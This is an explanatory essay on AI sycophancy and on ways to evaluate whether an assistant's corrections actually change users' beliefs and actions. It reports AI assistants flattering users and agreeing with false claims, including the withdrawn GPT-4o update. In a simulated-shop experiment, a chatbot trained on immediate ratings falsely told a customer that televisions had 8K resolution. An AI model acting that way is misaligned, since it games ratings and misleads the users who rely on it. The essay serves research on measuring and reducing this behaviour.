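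Who does the rating may also matter. Our student believes her textbook, so she is likely to think the assistant's correction is wrong, while a paid rater who looks up the solar cycle has no such reason to side with her. Shapira and colleagues suspect, but have not tested, that training on ratings from the people who wrote the prompts produces more sycophancy than training on ratings from independent raters.

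One proposed remedy is to subtract a penalty from the score of any answer that agrees with a false belief. In the sunspot example, a penalty of 0.2 points would cancel the raters' preference and leave the assistant agreeing 30% of the time, as before. The proposal cites earlier work in which a penalty of this type reduced sycophancy. But the developer has to know which of the users' beliefs are false. If the developer mistakes a true belief for a false one, the penalty would teach the assistant to dispute it.

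### The update that OpenAI withdrew

In late April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and withdrew it days later after users complained that it flattered them. OpenAI's *Expanding on sycophancy* explains that the update had added a reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, along with changes involving memory and fresher data. OpenAI believes these changes together weakened its primary reward signal (quoted in Willison, 2025). No published experiment removed the ratings reward and kept everything else, so we have only OpenAI's own estimate of how much the ratings contributed.

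Ratings also misled OpenAI when it decided whether to release the update. The company tests new models on a small number of users and looks at their thumbs ratings, their choices between pairs of answers and how much they use the model. According to *The User Is Always… a Genius!*, a DeepLearning.AI article, some of the company's testers felt the new model was slightly off, but good user ratings persuaded it to release the model. The complaints came once many people had the model and concerned its general manner, which people can't see in a single reply.

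OpenAI admitted in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* that it had focused too much on short-term feedback. It promised to weight long-term satisfaction heavily and to let users adjust how ChatGPT behaves. Research by Ibrahim and colleagues raises doubts about both remedies. Three weeks of use did not lower people's opinion of the sycophantic AI, and a majority picked it when given the choice.

Later models still tend to agree with users. On the three tests of opinion in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, GPT-5.4-mini with no special instructions matched the user's stated view 72% to 80% of the time, where 50% would be neutral. OpenAI and Anthropic have published advice for users, such as setting custom instructions, wording questions neutrally and starting a new conversation. This advice helps people who already suspect flattery, but our student has no reason to suspect it.

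### Users who dislike flattery

Some users notice flattery and resent it. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from a Reddit forum on ChatGPT in the second half of 2025. People described testing the chatbot with a deliberately weak business idea, asking the same question with a different slant, or comparing its verdict with another system's. One wrote that they had abandoned a project after realising that their confidence in it came from the chatbot's praise.

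Many of these people tried to avoid the flattery. About 8% of the discussions mentioned custom instructions meant to make ChatGPT more critical. Others skipped over the compliments, moved to a rival system or stopped asking for personal advice. Ratings may hardly reflect these reactions. People who leave for another assistant stop giving thumbs-down, so the remaining ratings come increasingly from people who don't mind the flattery.

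The forum was divided, however. Roughly 9.5% of the discussions expressed serious concern about sycophancy, and about 10% were positive about it or similar behaviour. Some people who valued it were dealing with trauma, depression or isolation, and said the chatbot's support had helped them. Both percentages are rough because Noshin and colleagues counted posts by matching word lists. People who post about flattery also probably feel more strongly about it than most users.

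Too much warmth can also reduce trust in an assistant. Noshin and colleagues cite experiments in which people trusted an agreeable AI less when it was also very friendly, because the combination seemed inauthentic or manipulative. Cheng and colleagues found a weaker effect, in which taking the user's side raised people's belief in the AI's integrity less when the reply was warm and human-like than when it was neutral.

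People probably want frankness most when they need an accurate judgement more than support. The Reddit complaints often concerned technical questions, business plans and health. In the experiment by Ibrahim and colleagues, people who chose the challenging AI were more likely than those who chose the sycophantic one to say that it gave the most objective advice. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* cites an international survey in which truthfulness was the value people most often said they wanted in AI. But it is easy to say that you want truthfulness in general, and participants in Cheng and colleagues' experiments often described the AI that always took their side as fair and objective. People can sincerely want an honest assistant and still rate a flattering one higher.

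### Rating an answer after its consequences

A developer could instead ask for the rating after the user has seen the outcome. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this in a simulated shop. A customer wants a product with a certain feature, and only the chatbot can see which of three products has it. The customer then buys one or leaves. Buying nothing scores 0, and buying something unsuitable scores −1. A suitable purchase scores the cheapest suitable price divided by the price paid, so paying $500 when $400 would have been enough scores 0.8.

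The researchers trained small language models on the judgements of a larger model that played the customer. When the simulated customer rated the conversation straight away, satisfaction rose during training while the true score fell. For one model, the true score fell below zero, so customers would have done better to buy nothing. In one example, none of the three televisions had the 8K resolution the customer wanted, but the chatbot claimed two did.

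Other models had the same training, except that the customer learned the outcome of the purchase before rating the chatbot. Satisfaction and the true score then rose together, and the chatbot in the television example said that none of the sets had 8K resolution. A disappointed customer would probably rate that answer poorly in the shop but appreciate it after getting home. Liang and colleagues also report that the models trained this way produced better outcomes and higher satisfaction in a study with human users.

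The method works because a customer's immediate rating depends on their expectations, which the chatbot can raise. The simulated outcomes did not depend on what the chatbot had said, so it gained nothing by exaggerating. According to Liang and colleagues, these outcomes can even be somewhat inaccurate without rewarding the chatbot for misleading customers.

Corrections often lack such a clear outcome. A buyer soon finds out whether a television has 8K resolution. But someone who never apologised after a quarrel doesn't see the friendship an apology might have saved, and if the exam has no question on sunspots, our student has no reason to change her rating. Asking them later would not help. Simulating the outcome might, but only if the simulation has the facts right. If it contained the same mistake as her textbook, it would show her getting full marks for the hundred-year cycle, and she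 would give a very high rating to the reply that left the mistake uncorrected.

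## How can an evaluation tell whether a correction worked?

An evaluation has to measure how a correction affected the people who received it, but most tests of AI assistants measure only the reply. Researchers send a model a set of requests, and a second model, the judge, marks whether each reply did the right thing. In *PhantomBench* (2026), the judge decides whether each reply abstained from answering, and the model's score is the share of replies that did not. Four people labelled a sample of 120 prompts and replies, and the judge agreed with them at least as often as they agreed with one another.

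A check like this shows that the judge assesses replies about as well as people do, but it doesn't measure how the replies affect a user's beliefs. Tests of sycophancy have the same limitation. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* had GPT-4o mark whether replies validated the user, avoided direct disagreement or accepted the user's assumptions. *Pushback in a Haystack* argues against giving each response a single label, because a reply can count as pushback and still leave the reader believing the error, as happened with many of its 300 participants.

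### Counting the users who are corrected

Suppose a developer compares two assistants on requests that each contain a false claim. All the numbers are invented.

| | Assistant A | Assistant B |
|---|---|---|
| False claims it disputes | 90% | 65% |
| Users it convinces when it disputes a claim | 20% | 50% |
| Users it corrects, out of all who made a false claim | 18% | 32.5% |

Suppose system A disputes 90% of users' false claims and convinces 20% of the users it disputes, while system B disputes 65% and convinces 50%. A judge model that scores only whether a system disputes the claim would put A ahead by 25 points, but B corrects nearly twice as many people (32.5% against 18%). To match B without disputing more claims, A would have to convince 36% of the users it disputes.

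The rate in the middle row can also mislead, because B may dispute only obvious errors, which people give up easily. If its developer got it to dispute 90% of false claims, and users accepted only a tenth of the extra corrections, B would correct 35% of users instead of 32.5%, but its rate of convincing people would fall from 50% to 39%. The fairest way to compare assistants is therefore by the share of all users with a false belief who end up corrected, including those whose claim the assistant didn't dispute.

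### A test with real users

Some people would drop a false claim without any correction, so the test also needs a control group. It could run like this:

1. Recruit people who might plausibly want the help, such as astronomy students, and give each of them requests that contain a claim. Half of the claims are true.
2. Ask them to rate the accuracy of each claim, among questions about other things.
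3. Randomly give each person either the assistant's reply or a control reply that offers the same help without commenting on the claim.
4. Ask for the ratings again, then ask what the reply said about the claim.
5. Set a task that depends on the claim, such as writing a revision note, and record what people do.
6. Ask both groups for the ratings again a few weeks later.

In their experiment on the attempt to assassinate Trump, Costello and colleagues used a chat about pets to measure how much belief would have fallen without the correction, and a fact sheet to test whether a conversation worked better than plain information. In tests of an everyday assistant, the most useful comparison is probably the reply users would otherwise have received.

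In their first study of financial misconceptions, Ross and colleagues used neutral beliefs as the comparison, to check whether talking to the chatbot simply weakened any opinion. People may have held their misconceptions more strongly at the start, so those beliefs had more room to weaken. Adjusting for this reduced the 30-point gap to 17.7 points, which was still statistically significant.

An evaluation needs true claims as well as false ones to detect an assistant that makes people doubt everything. All the statements in the human part of *Pushback in a Haystack* were false, so a participant who lowered her rating whenever a reply raised an objection would have looked well informed, even if she would have done the same with a true statement. The true and false claims should also resemble each other, or people can tell them apart by style. For their test of ChatGPT's fact-checks, DeVerna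 and colleagues chose 40 headlines from a pool of 317, using a pretest to balance them on qualities such as familiarity, sensationalism and apparent political slant.

An evaluation can tell whether a correction reached the user's work by observing what the user does. In the email study in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, the model that graded the drafts was not told which persona had given the feedback or whether a draft was the first or final one. A test of corrections could grade revision notes in the same way.

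A study needs more participants to detect a change in yes-or-no actions than in ratings. For an 80% chance of detecting a medium-sized difference in ratings (d = 0.5), it needs about 63 people per group. For the same chance of detecting a rise from 30% to 40% in the share of people who correct their notes, it needs about 350 per group.

### Scores for beliefs and actions

The ratings and the task yield three scores.

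| Score | Formula |
|---|---|
| Belief change | (rating after − rating before, correction group) − (rating after − rating before, control group) |
| Discernment | average belief in true claims − average belief in false claims |
| Follow-through | share of the correction group who act on the correct fact − share of the control group who do |

An evaluation can rank assistants differently depending on whether it measures belief change or discernment. In this invented example, people rate claims from 0 to 100 after reading a reply from one of two assistants or a control reply.

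| | Control reply | Assistant that sows doubt | Assistant that picks out errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Belief in true claims | 70 | 55 | 70 |
| Belief in false claims | 60 | 40 | 45 |
| Discernment | 10 | 15 | 25 |

The assistant that sows doubt lowers belief in false claims by 20 points, compared with 15 for the other, so it scores better if the test contains only false claims. But it also lowers belief in true claims by 15 points, while the other leaves it unchanged. Discernment, the gap between belief in true and false claims, therefore rises by 5 points with the doubt-sowing assistant and by 15 with the other. Half of the claims in the test are false, which favors the doubt-sowing assistant. If only one claim in ten were false, as might be closer to ordinary use, it would make beliefs 11.5 points less accurate on average (0.1 × 20 − 0.9 × 15), while the other would make them 1.5 points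 more accurate.

Researchers can also separate the two effects with measures from signal detection theory. AUC is the chance that a person rates a randomly chosen true item above a randomly chosen false one, and the criterion measures a general lean towards believing or doubting. *Beyond Belief* (2026) applied both to language models that judged misinformation after receiving messages meant to make them more careful. In one Llama model, three kinds of message, including one unrelated to the subject, shifted the criterion by about 0.3 but AUC by less than 0.005. The study tested models, so it isn't evidence of how people react, but it shows that a warning can look effective without improving judgement.

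### Good corrections accepted, bad ones resisted

The scores so far group the assistant's right and wrong corrections together. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, proposed two measures that separate them. A person gives an answer, sees the AI's advice and answers again. The measures leave out cases where the advice matched the first answer, because they don't show whether the person relied on it. Four outcomes remain, shown here for our student.

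| First answer | Assistant says | Final answer | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 years | 11 years | 11 years | Correct AI reliance |
| 100 years | 11 years | 100 years | Under-reliance |
| 11 years | 22 years | 11 years | Correct self-reliance |
| 11 years | 22 years | 22 years | Over-reliance |

The measures are two fractions:

Relative AI reliance = correct AI reliance / (correct AI reliance + under-reliance)

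Relative self-reliance = correct self-reliance / (correct self-reliance + over-reliance)

Separate rates for accepting good advice and resisting bad advice suit corrections well, because a correction always disagrees with the user. The two-option questions from Jones and colleagues, described earlier, can be rescored this way. People who had a conversation with the AI accepted 81% of its accurate corrections and resisted 52% of its wrong ones. Those who saw only a bare hint accepted 25% and resisted 68%. People who had a conversation were therefore much more likely to give up a wrong answer and somewhat more likely to give up a right one, which a single average would hide.

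Schemmer and colleagues tried the measures on 199 people who judged whether hotel reviews were genuine. They chose the reviews so that the AI was right half of the time. When the AI highlighted the words behind its verdict, relative AI reliance rose from 29.6% to 38.9%, and relative self-reliance fell from 71.9% to 69.5%. Because the fall in self-reliance was not significant, they conclude that the highlighting did more than make people follow the AI more often. But the 95% interval for that change runs from a fall of about 10 points to a rise of about 5, so the highlighting may have only made people more likely to follow both good and bad advice.

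*When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026) interprets a similar result more cautiously. Adding explanations to AI advice raised the share of appropriate responses by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. However, explanations increased compliance by a similar amount whether the advice was right or wrong. The share of appropriate responses presumably rose because the AI was usually right. When it was wrong, people overruled it 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them.

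Researchers haven't settled on a standard measure. Raees and Papangelis (2026), in *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance*, reviewed 22 studies and found that ten used Schemmer's approach and another ten used an older one based only on the advice and the final answer. Under the older approach, a student who already knew the right figure and heard the AI repeat it counts as having relied on the AI appropriately, even though it didn't help her.

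For numerical answers, *Measuring and mitigating overreliance to build human-compatible AI* (2025) describes the weight of advice, which is how far a person moves towards the AI's figure as a share of the distance between that figure and their first answer. A student who starts at 100 years, hears 11 and settles on 40 has a weight of 0.67 (60/89) but is still badly wrong. Her final answer also doesn't show how she reached it. *Behavioral Indicators of Overreliance During Interaction with Conversational Language Models* (2026) points out that outcome-based scores cannot distinguish people who accept advice after thinking about it from those who comply blindly, and argues for studying what users do during the conversation. An evaluation of corrections could record, for example, whether the student opened a source before changing her mind.

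### Can a language model stand in for the user?

Recruiting hundreds of people takes time and money, so researchers often have a language model play the user. This is useful only if the model reacts as people do. Huang (2026) tested this in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?* using WildChat, a public collection of real conversations with ChatGPT models. She found replies in which the assistant clearly agreed or disagreed with something the user had said, then compared the user's next message with one a simulator wrote for the same conversation. The main analysis covers 1,777 conversations. The table shows how often real users and a simulator based on GPT-6 Luna disputed what the assistant had said.

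| What the assistant did | Real users | Simulated user |
|---|---|---|
| Disagreed with the user | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| – when judged right | 19.3% | 21.1% |
| – when judged wrong | 23.8% | 48.8% |
| Agreed with the user | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| – when judged right | 7.2% | 16.2% |
| – when judged wrong | 12.2% | 58.1% |

Real users objected more than twice as often when the assistant disagreed with them than when it agreed, and whether it was right made little difference. The user simulator reacted mainly to whether the assistant was right. In one conversation, the assistant agreed with a user's mistaken argument about black holes. The real user repeated the argument, but the simulator explained what was wrong with it, even though it was supposed to hold the user's position.

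The third row of the table matters most for testing corrections. The simulator disputed the assistant's disagreement about as often as people did when the assistant was right, but twice as often as people did when it was wrong. A developer who relied on the simulator would conclude that users are good at catching an assistant's wrong corrections, when real users mostly don't dispute them.

Other simulators behaved more like real users. Claude Opus 5.5 objected to disagreement about 20 points more often than to agreement. The gap was 12 points among real users in the same conversations, but the simulator objected more than twice as often as they did overall. Showing Luna examples of real users' messages brought its overall rate of objections closer to theirs, but it still objected about equally often to agreement and disagreement. Telling it to use only knowledge that the user had shown restored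 the gap, but it still disputed about half of the wrong disagreements.

These comparisons come from existing conversations, so the cases where assistants disagreed may differ in other ways from those where they agreed. Language models also labelled the conversations, and two of them agreed only moderately on when the assistant was right. When Claude Opus 5.5 relabelled 150 of the disagreements, real users disputed 14% of the accurate ones and 27% of the wrong ones. The main figures may therefore somewhat understate how well people spot wrong corrections.

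In *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026) asked 391 people in Britain for their views on three topics, such as a universal basic income, before and after reading Reddit comments. Each of six language models then simulated every participant, using that person's demographics, personality and initial opinion. For five models, the average final opinion did not differ systematically from the real one, but all six simulated opinion changes that were more frequent and smaller than people's. They also chose the neutral option too often. When the models had to infer the initial opinions, the simulations failed altogether.

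A simulator with these habits might get the average belief change right but the number of corrected users wrong. If 20 in 100 people drop a false claim and the rest ignore the correction, the simulator might show nearly everyone becoming slightly less sure. Simulated users can help find obviously confusing replies before a study begins, but they can't yet provide the 20% and 50% figures in the comparison of the two assistants.

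### What conversation logs show

Conversation logs show how people behave when they aren't being paid to take part in a study. *Human–AI Collaboration at Scale* (Shao, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) analysed 249,834 Claude.ai conversations from late April and early May 2026. Anthropic's Clio tool, which uses language models to summarise conversations without exposing them, labelled each conversation using the researchers' definitions.

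About half of the conversations (49.7%) contained friction, meaning anything that slowed the user's progress, from a vague request to an error by the model. Users actively tried to recover in 78.7% of these. The friction was productive, leading to clarification, refinement or learning, in 81.5% of the cases where users challenged the model's reasoning and in 76.8% of those where they corrected a factual error. Rewording the request worked less well. Disagreement between users and assistants is evidently often useful, which is some reassurance for developers who fear that any friction will drive people away.

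The figures can't show whether the assistant's corrections worked. The definition of friction doesn't separate corrections from other interruptions, and a language model judged from the transcript alone whether the outcome was productive. If a user wrongly challenged an accurate correction and the assistant gave in, the conversation might still look productive. The researchers could see only grouped results, not individual conversations, and nobody asked users what they believed. The labels may also be less accurate than they seem, because the researchers refined the instructions for each one until the model matched their own judgements on ten sample conversations, and didn't report its accuracy on new ones.

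Most users don't say whether they accept a correction, which also makes its effect hard to judge. In Huang's data, 20.5% of users who replied to a disagreement disputed it, 5.7% said the assistant had misread their request, and 2.1% acknowledged its point. More than 70% did none of these. They may have accepted the correction, overlooked it or decided it wasn't worth arguing about, and the log looks much the same in each case. Users who left without replying add to the uncertainty, since people were slightly more likely to leave after a disagreement.

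A company could learn more from its logs if it randomly varied the wording of corrections and compared what users did next. Our student, for example, might ask her next question about an eleven-year cycle or keep writing about a hundred-year one. Even without a survey, this would give a rough measure of whether users acted on a correction, but only for users who mentioned the subject again.

### Attrition, guesswork and paid participants

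Even a well-designed study with real users can mislead if many participants don't return for the follow-up. In the financial study, the 41% who returned after ten days resembled the original group in age, gender, education, income and financial literacy, but that doesn't show whether irritated people stayed away. Costello and colleagues tested their conspiracy theory results by assuming that everyone who failed to return had gone back to their original belief. Under that harsh assumption, the financial study's 30-point effect would shrink to about 12 points.

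People may also give the answers they think the researchers want. A cover story reduces this problem. So does measuring neutral beliefs, as the financial study did, because participants who were merely being agreeable should have softened those too. Neither precaution eliminates the problem, so actions that participants don't recognise as part of the test, such as their choice of search terms, are valuable evidence.

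Of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed, 20 used members of the public or online workers, often on tasks unrelated to their expertise. The hotel-review participants earned 12 cents for each right answer, so mistakes hardly mattered to them. Pohl and colleagues also cite concerns that language models now write part of the responses researchers collect online. *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap* disabled pasting into the text box where people drafted their emails, but participants could still retype a chatbot's answer.

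### When nobody agrees on the answer

Belief change, discernment and the reliance measures all require researchers to know which claims are true. This is easy for the solar cycle, though even exam answer keys contain errors. *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026) notes that personal and moral advice may have no single correct answer. If a user asks whether to end a friendship, a score that counts movement towards the assistant's view measures only how much the assistant influenced the user.

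Many such questions contain facts that researchers can check. For example, a user may believe that her friend never replied to her when the reply is in her inbox. An evaluation can score whether she has the fact right after the correction, without scoring her decision. For the parts that can't be checked, researchers could test whether she can state the best argument on the other side, though an assistant might teach her the argument without helping her decide.

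### Rewarding persuasion

A developer who can measure belief change can also train an assistant to increase it. An assistant trained only for that would learn to use whatever changes people's beliefs, including the kind of invented evidence that raised belief in false theories in the experiments by Costello and colleagues.

Training on discernment would be safer, because the model would lose points for talking people out of true beliefs. But a discernment score doesn't measure how the model persuades people. An assistant could improve a user's discernment by frightening her out of a false belief or by citing a study that doesn't exist. Developers would therefore have to check the accuracy of the arguments separately, and could ask users afterwards whether they object to how the assistant persuaded them.

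Testing corrections raises ethical problems. The control group has to keep its errors for a while, and measuring relative self-reliance requires giving some people wrong corrections. Researchers can correct both groups at the end, as Costello and colleagues did within minutes for the people their AI had misled. If there is a follow-up weeks later, the control group must stay uncorrected until then, which is acceptable when the error concerns sunspots. If it concerned the dose of a medicine, researchers would have to use an imaginary patient and accept a less realistic test.
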